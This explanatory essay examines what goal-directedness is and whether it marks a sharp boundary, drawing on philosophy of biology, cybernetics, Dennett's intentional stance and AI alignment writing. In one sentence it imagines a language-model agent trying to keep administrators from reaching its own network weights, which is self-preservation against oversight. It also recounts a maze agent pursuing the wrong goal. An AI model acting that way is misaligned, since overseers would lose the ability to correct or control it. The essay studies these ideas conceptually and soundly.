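# What goal-directed agency is, and whether a sharp line separates it from narrower systems

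## What does it mean to say that a system has a goal?

A system is goal-directed when an outcome it tends to bring about across varying conditions explains at least part of its behaviour. When a woman crossing town to see her dentist finds her usual street blocked by roadworks, she takes another, and the appointment explains both routes. People talk similarly about things that are nothing like a person. They say that a thermostat is trying to keep the room warm, a wasp wants to feed her young, evolution is after fitter animals, and a chess program is playing for a win. Philosophers call the study of goals teleology, from *telos*, the Greek for "end" or "goal". They have disagreed from the start about where a living thing's goal lies. Plato placed it outside the living thing, with a divine craftsman, and Aristotle placed it inside.

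An agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals. Some authors also require features such as planning, mental states or a body that maintains itself.

### Outcomes, functions and purposes

A stone dropped from a roof lands on the ground every time, but few people would say that it was aiming for the ground. Reliability alone doesn't make an outcome a goal. Recovering from a disturbance isn't enough either. A marble in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom from any starting point, and it rolls back if someone nudges it. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, counts the marble among the systems that only seem to have goals and that a definition has to exclude, which turns out to be surprisingly hard.

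A system can also have a goal it never reaches. A salmon can be heading for the stream where it hatched even though the stream has dried up, so its arrival can't explain the swimming. Tugby, in *Teleology*, makes a similar point about a knife, whose function is to cut even if it never cuts anything. This largely answers an old worry that explaining things by their goals means letting the future cause the past. Whatever explains the behavior must already be there, as a disposition, an inner state or a history.

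One outcome usually fits several goals. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse that eats a piece of cheese was after that piece, any piece, or just an end to its hunger, and whether it would still go for the cheese if it could only eat it later. The eating looks identical in each case. The possible goals differ in what the mouse would have done in other circumstances, so an experimenter who wants to tell them apart has to move the cheese or swap it for something else.

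Having a function is different from having a goal. The heart's function is to pump blood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* describes one family of accounts on which this is its function because pumping explains, through natural selection, why animals have hearts. On another, it is because pumping keeps the organism going, which in turn keeps the heart going. According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers who work on functions want an account that separates them from lucky usefulness (noses hold up glasses, but that isn't what noses are for) and makes sense of malfunction. None of this requires the heart to pursue anything. Okasha gives the example of a stag's antlers. It makes sense to ask what they are for, but not what their goal is, because antlers don't do anything that could count as pursuit.

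Goals and functions are still related. Tugby defends the view that a part has a function when it contributes to a goal of the larger system, as a thermostat's metal strip does by gauging temperature. When a behaviour has both a goal and a function, they are usually the same. Attracting mates, for example, is both the goal and the function of a bird's dance. But they can differ, as they do for freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water over the course of a day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around the plankton roughly constant, which an experimenter can check with lamps, and he took its function to be a steady oxygen supply. Okasha thinks Wright had the biology slightly wrong and that the benefit is more likely something like avoiding predators, but on either account the function differs from the goal.

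A designer's purpose comes from outside the artifact. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, traces the long history of the idea that artifacts get their purpose from an external source while organisms seem to have purposes of their own. Artifacts that learn complicate this distinction, because they can become good at something their designers didn't intend. In an experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained an artificial agent to find cheese in computer-generated mazes, always putting the cheese in the upper right corner. When they then put it in random places, the agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

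*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network closely related to this agent's, trained with the cheese somewhere in a five-by-five region at the top right. That network went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others, so it seems too simple to say that the agent's real goal was the corner.

### The test cases

The proposed definitions run into problems when applied to specific cases, even though they sound reasonable in the abstract. *Comparison of terms related to agency*, an online checklist, tests a set of such terms against eight examples, including a bottlecap, a plant and a rocket's targeting system, and these are enough to show most of the disagreements.

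- A falling stone drops when someone lets go of it, and stops when it hits something.
- A thermostat senses the temperature of a room, switches the heating on when the room is colder than a set point, and switches it off again when the room is warm enough.
- A digger wasp stings a cricket to paralyse it, drags it to her burrow, drops it at the entrance, runs down inside, comes back out and pulls it in, a sequence that NC State's *Case Study* presents as highly rigid. Popular accounts add that she will repeat the inspection endlessly if someone keeps moving the cricket, but Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traces this to an observation of 1879 and finds that later experiments don't clearly bear it out.
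- A mouse in a maze smells cheese and makes its way towards it, turning left or right at each junction.
- A chess program works through possible sequences of moves, scores the positions they lead to, and plays the move that scores best. It does this for chess and for nothing else.
- Natural selection makes heritable traits more common when their bearers leave more offspring. Over enough generations it has produced eyes and wings.
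- A human being makes plans for this afternoon and for retirement, finds another way when a plan fails, and quite often gives up or changes her mind.
- A language-model agent is a program that has learned to produce text, connected to software that carries out some of that text as commands and feeds back the results. Somebody gives it a task and it works through the steps. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine one on a server, perhaps trying to stop administrators from getting at the numbers that make up its own network.

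The chess program is the clearest example of a narrow system among the eight because it performs well on one task and its skill does not transfer to others.

### Policies, utility functions and world models

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse's whole policy is to go towards the cheese with probability 0.8. A policy describes what a system does or would do, but not why. Even the stone has a trivial policy, since it can do only one thing.

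A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Suppose getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. If the mouse gets the cheese 80% of the time, its expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. A mouse that always went the right way would score 1, and one that chose by coin flip would score 0. The scale is arbitrary, since doubling every number or adding five to each leaves the preferences unchanged.

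The designers of a learning system often write down a similar function, called a reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of the cheese maze in which the reward is +1 for collecting the cheese, and a policy is optimal if it takes any shortest path there. But the trained system may not pursue the reward its designers wrote down, as the agent that preferred the corner had already shown.

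For any behaviour, an observer can write a utility function that gives 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to everything else. Even the stone maximises a utility function of this kind when it falls. We therefore learn nothing about a system from being told that it maximises some utility function, and any definition that uses utility functions has to add a restriction.

A world model is internal information that a system can use to predict the results of possible actions. The chess program has one for a very small world, because it can work out from the rules what position follows any move. LessWrong's *Goal-Directedness*, a wiki page that several alignment researchers edited, describes agents that represent a desired state of the world, compare it with a representation of the current state, and plan a way from one to the other. The page also allows for implicit goal-directedness. A simple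 learning system may map each situation directly to an action, with no stored goal or plan, and still act so that its surroundings converge on a particular state.

Whether such a system has a goal depends on the type of definition. A behavioural definition is based on what a system does or would do. The best-known behavioural approach builds on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A structural definition requires certain inner parts, such as a represented goal, a world model or a search process. Suppose two chess programs play identical moves in every position, but one searches ahead and the other looks up each position in an impossibly large table filled in using the first program. Because they behave identically, a behavioural definition must classify them the same way, whereas a structural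 definition may count the first as goal-directed but not the second.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel argued for behavioural definitions on the grounds that behaviour is what people observe. Nobody, he noted, inspects the inner program of a tadpole before judging that its development has an endpoint. Okasha replies that this confuses how we can tell that something is goal-directed with what makes it so. His reply seems right, but it only removes one argument for behavioural definitions and gives no reason to prefer structural ones.

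### What alignment researchers want from a definition

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to get AI systems to do what people intend, took up this question because many of their scenarios of harm depend on an AI system that pursues goals, as MacDermott and colleagues note. Some researchers have proposed building systems that don't pursue goals, and doing that deliberately requires some idea of what it means to have a goal.

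A review of this literature lists five properties that a good account should respect. The reviewers gathered these tests from other people's writing and did not necessarily share the intuitions behind them.

Any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function, so an account of goal-directedness has to restrict what counts as a goal. Human well-being should count, while "choose actions that begin with the letter A" probably shouldn't. The account should also help explain behaviour. Citing the goal should predict what the system does more accurately, or with less effort, than describing its mechanism, and this advantage should grow as the system becomes more goal-directed. A goal-directed system should also generalise, meaning that it adapts when its environment changes. Psychologists similarly contrast goal-directed behaviour with habit, which is quick and takes little effort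 but is inflexible.

Far-sightedness, the fourth, matters mostly to alignment researchers. They tend to worry about plans that unfold over long periods, so they expect a more goal-directed system to give weight to more distant consequences. Hardly anyone outside alignment research requires far-sightedness, and a rat that presses a lever for food can count as goal-directed without thinking about next week.

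The last property is a link with competence, and the reviewers distinguished two aspects of it. The first is how far a system can get towards its goal. Only a minimum of this ability seems necessary, since a bad chess player may be trying to win just as much as a good one. The second is how efficiently the system moves towards its goal, which should increase with goal-directedness.

One reader objected to the whole method. The reader said that if the point is to assess arguments about AI risk, researchers should look for a definition on which those arguments work, and if there isn't one, that counts against the arguments. This is a fair challenge for alignment purposes, but it has less force for a biologist studying wasps.

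### Three meanings of "sharp"

People who ask whether a sharp boundary separates goal-directed agents from narrower systems may want an exact cut-off, a rule that puts every case on one side or the other. An exact cut-off can still be arbitrary. The voting age is one example, since people change little the night before they turn eighteen.

They may instead be asking whether there is a natural cluster, meaning a set of properties that occur together, with few cases in between. Living birds have feathers, wings, beaks and hard-shelled eggs, and hardly any other living animal has most of these, so someone who learns that an animal has feathers can confidently predict the rest. Okasha doubts that goal-directed processes in general form such a cluster. The usual examples include the growth of an embryo, the regulation of body temperature and the writing of an article, and a scientist can't learn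 how one of these works by studying another. A narrower class, such as systems that plan, might come closer to being a natural cluster.

The remaining possibility is a threshold, where a gradual change in one quantity produces a large change in behaviour. Epidemics are the standard example. If 100 people have an infection and each case leads to 0.9 new ones, the expected number of new cases in the fiftieth round is about 0.5 (100 × 0.9⁵⁰). If each case leads to 1.1 new ones, the number is more than 11,000. The two diseases need not differ in kind, because the infection rate can rise smoothly from 0.9 to 1.1.

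A concept can have vague edges and still pick out a real class. Fossils of feathered dinosaurs blur the line around birds, but birds are still a real class. Okasha makes the same point about the distinction between real and merely apparent intentions in animals, which can have borderline cases as well as clear ones on either side. So a digger wasp that nobody can classify would count against an exact cut-off, but not against the other two claims, the cluster and the threshold. Refuting the cluster would require finding that in-between cases are common, and refuting the threshold would require showing that behaviour changes smoothly across the whole range.

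## Can a goal be read from how a system responds to disturbance?

A homing torpedo turns when the ship it is chasing turns. Someone who doesn't know what is inside the torpedo can still work out what it is heading for by moving the ship and watching. A long tradition in engineering and philosophy generalises this into a behavioural definition, in which a system's goal is the end it keeps coming back to when pushed off course.

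### Purpose as negative feedback

The tradition owes a lot to an unsuccessful wartime project. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering describes how Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The work led Wiener to think of purpose as reducing the gap between the current state and some other state.

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classified behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a final condition in which the system has a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. They conceded that "may be interpreted" is vague. Most of the definition's content comes from negative feedback, in which signals from the goal indicate the size of the current error and the system uses them to restrain movements that would overshoot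 the goal.

Suppose the ship's noise reaches the torpedo from 20 degrees to the left of its heading. The steering turns the torpedo by some multiple *k* of that error, and the microphones measure again, so each round leaves an error of (1 − *k*) times the previous one. If *k* = 0.5, the error shrinks from 20 degrees to 10, 5 and then 2.5. If the ship turns, the error jumps and the loop starts to shrink it again. If *k* = 2.5, the error goes from 20 degrees to −30, 45 and then −67.5, and the torpedo swings further off with every correction. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe this failure in a machine that chases a moving light. They compare it with the tremor of patients with cerebellar damage, whose hands shake more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

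Their account excludes several machines built for a purpose. A clock runs in an orderly way but doesn't move towards any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but someone can also fire it at random, so hitting a target isn't part of how the gun itself works.

A snake's strike is harder to classify. It is so fast that the snake can't use anything it sees after launch to correct it, so a frog that jumps at that moment escapes. Rosenblueth and colleagues say that all purposeful behaviour needs some signal from the goal at some time, but they also allow for purposeful behaviour that receives no signal once the movement has begun. The two claims are compatible because the snake saw the frog beforehand. But whether the snake corrects for disturbances depends on whether we consider a single strike or a whole afternoon of hunting.

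The classification also requires purposeful behaviour to be active, meaning that the system itself supplies the energy for what it does. A thrown stone is passive because its energy comes from the throw, and this condition seems to exclude the marble in the bowl too. But the paper also lists the soaring flight of a bird as passive, since the bird only controls energy that stays outside it. A gull gliding home to its nest would then have no purpose. A thermostat on a wall meets the condition only if we count the furnace, which supplies the heat, as part of the system.

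### Persistence and plasticity

Later accounts dropped the energy condition and the signal from the goal, and relied only on the pattern of behaviour. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, credit Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel with identifying two marks of a goal-directed system: persistence, which is returning to a path towards the goal after a deviation, and plasticity, which is finding such a path from various starting points.

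McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, illustrate persistence and plasticity with a bacterium swimming towards food. It shows persistence because, on average, it keeps moving to where the food is more concentrated, even though the water and its own imperfect steering constantly knock it off line. It shows plasticity because it can enter the food gradient at any point and start climbing from there. A thrown ball has no persistence, because it doesn't return to its old path when a gust of wind deflects it. Neither definition refers to a mind, so we can apply both to a bacterium without deciding what, if anything, it wants.

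The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite defined plasticity more exactly. For a system in its present state and an outcome *G*, *V*(*G*) contains every possible set of surrounding conditions in which the system's behaviour would bring *G* about. The behaviour is plastic with respect to *G* if *V*(*G*) has more than one member. For the mouse in the maze, if *G* is "reaching the cheese", *V*(*G*) might contain "cheese on the left", "cheese on the right" and "cheese on the right with one corridor blocked".

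### The cat at the empty mousehole

The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two objections to this tradition. The first is about missing goals, like the salmon's dried-up stream. A cat may crouch in front of a mousehole that the mouse left that morning. She is surely waiting for a mouse, but if purpose requires signals from the goal, she has no purpose, because there is no mouse for the signals to come from.

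Braithwaite's version can account for a cat waiting for a mouse that isn't there, because *V*(*G*) covers conditions the cat might have met as well as those she actually meets. If there had been a mouse and it had put its nose out, she would have caught it. A feedback theorist can say something similar about a thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room with the windows open on a cold night. The room never reaches 20 degrees, but the error that drives the heating is the gap between a reading and the setting on the dial, so no part of the room has to be at 20 degrees.

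Scheffler's second objection is that too many goals qualify once hypothetical conditions count. Suppose the cat's owner sometimes brings out cream when he finds her at the hole. Crouching there then gets her cream under many conditions, so her crouching is plastic with respect to cream as well, even though nobody thinks she is waiting for cream.

We could test the cat as an experimenter would test the mouse with the cheese, by putting the cream in the kitchen and seeing whether she stays at the hole. Tests like these can rule out many possible goals, but they can't separate outcomes that occur together in every test anyone can run. For example, catching a mouse always leaves one fewer at large in the house, yet it would be odd to say that the cat's goal is to reduce the mouse population.

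Another reply is that the cat's inner representation of a mouse settles which outcome is her goal. This may well be true of cats, but it replaces the behavioural definition with a structural one, and it doesn't help identify the goals of bacteria.

### Does the marble have a goal?

The marble in the bowl is both persistent and plastic with respect to the bottom. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls a similar case the equilibrium problem. A woodpecker hunting for grubs and a pendulum returning to rest both tend towards an easily identifiable end, though anyone can tell them apart. Physics makes the problem worse because, as Patrick Suppes notes in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, physicists can state classical mechanics in teleological language using extremal principles. These describe a moving body as taking, out of all the paths open to it, the one that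 minimizes a certain quantity (or at least gives it a value that tiny changes of path barely affect).

Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the variables controlling the outcome be independent of one another. McShea and Babcock give his favourite example, an engine with a governor that damps variations in its speed. Considered apart from the governor, the engine's speed and the opening of the valve that feeds it could each take any value regardless of the other. For example, the laws of nature allow a slow engine with a nearly closed valve. The governor coordinates the two by adjusting the valve in response to the speed.

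For the marble, the variables are its distance *x* from the bottom and the force pulling it back. For small distances in a round bowl of radius *R*, that force is roughly *mgx*/*R*, where *m* is the marble's mass and *g* is the strength of gravity. According to Nagel, the marble isn't regulating anything, because the distance determines the force by the laws of mechanics.

It is doubtful that this condition, though plausible, excludes the marble, because the verdict depends on which variables we pick. A marble three centimetres from the bottom can be moving at any speed in any direction, so its position and velocity are independent, and both help determine where it goes next. Nagel could answer that velocity isn't what brings the marble back. But the link between the marble's distance from the bottom and the force that returns it holds only for a bowl of that shape. On a flat plate the force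 disappears, much as the link between speed and valve disappears when someone removes the governor. While the governor is attached and working, the engine's speed does fix the valve's opening. Nagel needs a reason to treat the governor as removable and the curve of the bowl as given, and the laws of nature don't supply one.

His requirement may still reflect a real difference. The engine has a separate part whose job is to respond to speed, and the marble has no such part. But this difference lies in how the engine is built, and disturbing the engine's speed and watching it recover would not reveal it.

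Bedau's own explanation is that the pendulum lacks a connection with value. Roughly, there is something good about the woodpecker getting the grub, but nothing good about the pendulum hanging straight down. This distinguishes the two cases, but it abandons the idea of reading goals from responses to disturbance, because how a woodpecker responds to being disturbed doesn't show what is good for it.

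### Fields that guide

McShea and Babcock count the marble as goal-directed. Their field theory tries to explain how anything manages to be persistent and plastic, which the definitions of those terms leave open. They argue that a goal-directed entity always sits inside something larger that guides it, which they call a field. A field is physical and can act on the entity wherever it strays. The torpedo's field is the sound spreading out from the ship, and a sea turtle's is the earth's magnetic field, which it follows to the beach where it hatched. Because the field is still there after a deviation, it can redirect the entity (persistence), and because it covers a wide area, the entity can start from anywhere inside it (plasticity).

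The theory's best examples are cases where part of the explanation lies outside the animal. A dung beetle rolls its ball of dung away from the pile in a straight line, so that other beetles don't steal it. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view of the night sky, the beetles lost their way, while beetles that could see the Milky Way rolled straight. The beetle steers with its nerves and muscles, but it gets its direction from the sky. McShea and Babcock draw a similar contrast between two watches. An old mechanical watch that falls behind stays behind until someone resets it, whereas a watch in radio contact with a phone corrects itself.

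Field theory explains well cases like the cat's, in which the goal is missing. If a storm has washed the turtle's beach away, the turtle still swims to the place because the magnetic field that guides it is still there. The theory does less well with multiple goals. A decoy that makes the noise of a ship will attract the torpedo just as well as a ship will. Because the sound field is the same in both cases, it can't be used to determine whether the torpedo seeks ships or noise.

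Critics may also suspect that anything can be a field. Babcock and McShea discuss a case they think is especially difficult, the migration of caribou, which often move to escape mosquitoes. A single mosquito is much smaller than a caribou and hardly surrounds it, but the Alaskan arctic has roughly 96 million pounds of mosquitoes at the summer peak, and they can take up to 300 millilitres of blood a day from one animal. Babcock and McShea argue that at that scale the swarm works like a chemical gradient, and the herd drifts towards the thinner parts of it. They also count advertising, social groups, and a person's own wants and intentions as fields.

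They answer the charge of overbreadth by saying that "field" is no more permissive than "mechanism", a word biologists use freely. This is a fair defence of the word but a weaker defence of a theory of goals, because hardly anyone uses "has a mechanism" to distinguish things that have goals from things that don't. *Living systems are targeted*, a 2025 critique, challenges the theory on biological grounds. It describes the theory as embracing an artifact model, in which every system, including every organism, is a by-product of its relations with fields.

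A magazine essay on field theory, reproduced in part on the blog (Roughly) Daily, claims that the theory "even explains falling rocks". But McShea and Babcock also use a thrown ball as their example of something that lacks persistence. Both claims can be right because they concern different ends. A falling stone that is deflected won't return to its old path or land on the old spot, but it will still reach the ground. Whether it counts as persistent therefore depends on how broadly we describe its end. Anyone who identifies goals this way has to specify how narrow the end must be compared with the range of starting points.

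### Small targets and large basins

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020), written for AI alignment researchers, builds that comparison into the definition. It defines an optimizing system by three things:

- a basin of attraction, which is a set of configurations that the system might start in;
- a target set, which is a smaller set of configurations inside the basin;
- a tendency to move from anywhere in the basin to the target set, and to keep doing so when something perturbs the system on the way.

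The "system" here includes everything involved, so when people build a house, it includes the builders, the bricks and the site. Flint doesn't assume that one part optimizes and another is optimized. Mathematicians who study dynamical systems would call the target set an attractor. The clause about perturbation adds little to the other two, since a system that is still in its basin after a push will head for the target anyway. The important question is how far the system can be pushed without leaving the basin.

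One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with the guess *x* = 1 and repeatedly adjusts *x* to lower (*x*² − 2)². At each step it calculates the slope of that function, 4*x*(*x*² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of the slope from *x*. The first slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004, and the guesses eventually settle near 1.41421. If someone overwrites *x* with 3 halfway through, the slope becomes 84 and the next guess is 2.916, but the program still reaches the same answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong result if someone overwrote a variable it was using.

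Flint takes the basin to include every number that the computer can store, which is too broad. The program goes to −1.41421 if it starts at −1, never moves if it starts at 0, and goes to ever larger numbers if it starts at 100. These cases don't undermine the definition, but they show that the edge of a basin can be hard to guess even for a program of a few lines.

A ball in a valley passes the test. The basin is the whole valley, the target is the bottom, and the ball gets there even if someone moves or shoves it on the way. It won't get there if someone turns it into a cube. If we add a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom, the basin and the target stay the same, but the robot can lift the ball over a wall built across the slope. The system with the robot can withstand more kinds of disturbance, so Flint counts it as the more robust optimizing system. It is also more fragile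 in one way, since a single wrong bit in the robot's memory could stop it or make it carry the ball uphill.

A tree also passes this test. Its basin contains every arrangement of soil, air and tissue that includes a living tree of that kind, from a seed upwards, and its target contains those in which the tree is fully grown. It keeps growing if someone strips its leaves or moves the soil around it, and it may sprout a new trunk if someone fells it. No part of the tree does the optimizing for the rest, not even the DNA, which can do nothing without the cells around it. Flint therefore calls the tree an optimizing system and reserves the term "goal-directed agent" for things like the robot.

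Billiard balls rolling around a table fail the test, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite also fails, because a push moves it into a new orbit and it stays there.

### The bottle cap

The bottle cap example comes from Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, which credits it to Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. It is an objection to a different definition, on which a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system didn't exist or did something random. A bottle keeps far more water with a cap than without one, so by this definition the cap optimizes the amount of water in the bottle. Filan thinks the cap is just a rigid object, and that the optimizing happened when somebody designed it.

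Some definitions can exclude a cap just because it is so easy to describe as a rigid object. Filan therefore adds a second example, his liver. It is complicated, and without it he would die and earn no money, but it isn't optimizing his bank balance.

Flint's definition correctly excludes the bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but doesn't bring it there. Water reliably ends up in the bottle only if it is already there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin of attraction, and a drop that gets out has no tendency to go back in. A reader of Filan's post reached a similar conclusion by imagining a superintelligent bottle cap, with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. It would stay on however people tried to remove it, while an ordinary cap stays on in far fewer circumstances.

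Flint describes a person earning money, together with the economy around her, as an optimizing system, and her liver as a necessary part of it. Flint rejects the question of whether the liver is the part that does the optimizing, comparing it to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. That may be the right answer for livers, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know which of several machines in a building is pursuing a goal.

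Filan draws the opposite conclusion, that a good definition should refer to the system's internal workings. One of his reasons is that someone worried about what a program will optimize for would like to find out before running it, and disturbing a program means running it. In a later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he notes that the definition he was criticizing can also exclude real optimizers. Suppose a thermostat has an identical spare that takes over the moment the first one fails. Although the first thermostat is controlling the temperature, removing it would make no difference to the temperature.

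### What these accounts let in

Most of the test cases count as goal-directed under any of these definitions, at least under some description of the goal. The thermostat and the mouse clearly qualify. The wasp does too, because she drags the cricket back to the burrow entrance after an experimenter moves it away. That is recovery from a disturbance, however we interpret her going down to inspect the burrow again. Natural selection qualifies under field theory, because Babcock and McShea treat a lineage as something that its ecological surroundings guide over many generations. A language-model agent qualifies to the extent that it still finishes its task after a command fails. Even the falling stone qualifies under Flint's definition, though only barely, because in a closed room it moves from any height to the much smaller set of positions on the floor.

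The chess program passes too, with its opponent's moves as the disturbances. If the opponent is weak enough, the program can start from a wide range of positions and reach one of the relatively few in which it has won. But it cannot recover if the opponent sweeps the pieces off the board. It is reasonable to call a system narrow when it withstands only a few kinds of disturbance, even if it withstands those extremely well.

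So if there is a line in these accounts, it separates things that settle towards something from things that don't, such as clocks, satellites and billiard balls. People and thermostats fall on the same side of it, and the systems on that side differ only in degree. Flint describes "a continuous gradient of increasing robustness to perturbations", and McShea and Babcock rank systems by how many levels of guidance are nested inside them, so that a ball in a bowl is minimally goal-directed and a beetle much more so.

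These rankings may not agree, since a deeply nested system won't necessarily recover from more disturbances than a simple one. McShea (2016) argues in *Freedom and purpose in biology* that persistence and plasticity arise when an entity is partly free to wander and partly directed by a field, which suggests another measure. Robustness also varies with the kind of disturbance. A tree can survive the loss of its trunk, which a person can't, but a person can walk round a wall. Which is more robust overall depends on how much weight we give each kind of disturbance.

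Even if goal-directedness comes in degrees, some systems may still form a natural cluster. McShea and Babcock think differences in complexity could produce something like the observed gap between living and non-living things, or there could be many intermediate cases. They want biologists to investigate which is true.

Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that part of the discontinuity between humans and other mammals might lie in the order of prediction they can manage. A cat that runs to where the mouse will be is making a first-order prediction, because it has to foresee one path. A person throwing a stone at a moving target is making a second-order prediction, because they have to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a bow takes a higher order still. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that rats and dogs probably can't manage the third or fourth order. They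 offered no experiment to support the suggestion, and they described the divisions in their own classification as arbitrary.

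## Is goal-directedness in the system or in the description?

Whether a falling stone counts as persistent depends on how broadly we describe its destination, and whether a thermostat supplies its own energy depends on whether we count the furnace as part of it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held, roughly, that a system has goals if treating it as though it had them is a good way to predict its behavior, and he didn't regard this dependence on description as a defect.

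### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Suppose a woman wants to know what her chess computer will do next. If she takes the physical stance, she tries to calculate it from the laws of physics and the electrical state of every part, which she could never finish doing. If she takes the design stance, she ignores the physics and assumes the machine works as its makers intended, so pressing "new game" will set up the pieces. If she takes the intentional stance, she treats the machine as a rational player that knows where the pieces are and wants to win, and asks what such a player would do. According to *Dennett's Ark* in the London Review of Books, Dennett sometimes extended the intentional stance even to a thermostat.

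Each step away from physics makes prediction easier but less accurate. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) holds that when predictions conflict, the physical stance beats the design stance and the design stance beats the intentional stance, but that the more accurate predictions usually take too much computation to be practical. In chess, the intentional stance typically rules out only about 90% of the legal moves, but narrowing thirty moves to three is still very useful. An observer can predict that a man will duck when someone throws a brick at him just by supposing that he sees it coming and would rather not be hit. Nobody could make the same prediction by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from his eye to his muscles.

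### Why usefulness might mark something real

A useful way of talking can still be false, so Dennett needs a reason to think that the intentional stance describes something real. His argument starts with pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. The printing rule alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, which produces five black squares. A computer then adds random errors.

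You can send someone such a picture by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits, or by stating the rule and listing the exceptions. If nine dots are wrong, naming each one takes about ten bits, so the exceptions take 90 bits and the rule a few more. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, a code suited to that error rate still shortens the description to about 730 bits. If each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, no code is shorter than the full list on average, and the squares are gone. Dennett concludes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody has found that description. The squares would therefore be real even to creatures with different eyes, who might never notice them.

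He then considers the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and every other cell is off. These rules are the whole physics of the grid, and anyone can use them to predict the next tick perfectly. In principle, someone could arrange trillions of these cells into a working computer that plays chess. An observer who realised what it was doing could guess its next move in her head, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. Her guess could be wrong if the program played badly or stray cells drifted in and broke it. But she knows the physics completely, so the intentional stance is useful for more than making up for ignorance of it.

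The philosopher Robert Nozick raised the case of an alien that can compute all the physics and so doesn't need the intentional stance. Dennett answered that the alien would miss something real, as *Dennett y el realismo fisicista* explains. In the earlier example of the woman crossing town to see her dentist, the alien could predict each of her footsteps without noticing that a different street would have led her to the same appointment. If it also calculated what she would have done on the other streets, it would notice this, but it would then have found the pattern we describe when we say where she wants to go.

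### Fodor's objection

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs and desires are real only if the pattern also shows up as structures in the brain, written in an inner language of thought. Otherwise, he thought, nothing would explain why our predictions succeed. On his account, people's behaviour is like the dot pictures, with a clean process underneath and noise on top. He would say the woman takes the other street because something in her head represents the appointment.

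This objection is most convincing when two systems behave identically. A chess program that searches ahead and one that looks up the same moves in an enormous table are equally predictable from the intentional stance. If having a goal only means that attributing the goal helps predict behavior, both programs have the goal of winning to the same degree.

Dennett answers Fodor with a second set of pictures. He had a computer scatter black dots most thickly around five centres, then repeatedly pick three dots in a column at random and give all three the majority colour. This produced fairly sharp-edged squares, although no step told the computer to draw squares. A careful observer can tell these pictures from the earlier ones because their edges are more often a dot or so out of place. But someone who just wants to know where the black areas are can use the same short description for both.

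The second set of pictures shows that an orderly pattern need not come from an orderly mechanism, but not that having a goal consists in displaying such a pattern. Someone who agrees with Fodor can accept that the pattern in the table's moves is real and still deny that the table wants anything, just as we can accept that a marble ends up at the bottom of the bowl without thinking that it wants to be there.

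In *Really Real Patterns*, Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter criterion, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If a system clearly has the pattern, a short program can interpret it that way. This criterion seems to rule out some contrived interpretations. Somebody could write a dictionary that matches the successive positions of a falling stone to the moves of a famous chess game, but the dictionary would have to contain the whole game.

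### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

Dennett's view would be empty if every system fitted the intentional stance equally well, and the utility function that rewards a system for exactly what it did suggests that this is nearly so. The same trick works for a whole policy, including what the system would have done in other circumstances. Take a deterministic policy π, which chooses the action π(*h*) after any history *h* of what the system has sensed and done so far. Define a utility function *U* over complete histories as follows:

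- *U* = 1 if at every step the system took the action π(*h*);
- *U* = 0 otherwise.

The policy π scores 1 whatever its surroundings do, and any policy with a chance of acting differently from π scores less.

Shah's 2018 *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* uses this fact against a common argument in AI alignment. Coherence arguments are meant to show that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility is using a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and does better in at least one situation. Suppose a man will pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for juice, and another to swap juice for tea. A trader can repeat these swaps until the man has no pennies left. Some people took such arguments to show that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility and therefore pursue goals.

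The second step doesn't follow. Shah's reasoning, as set out in the reply *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, is that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't make behaviour goal-directed. Even the man with the drinks is maximising utility if he values going round in circles.

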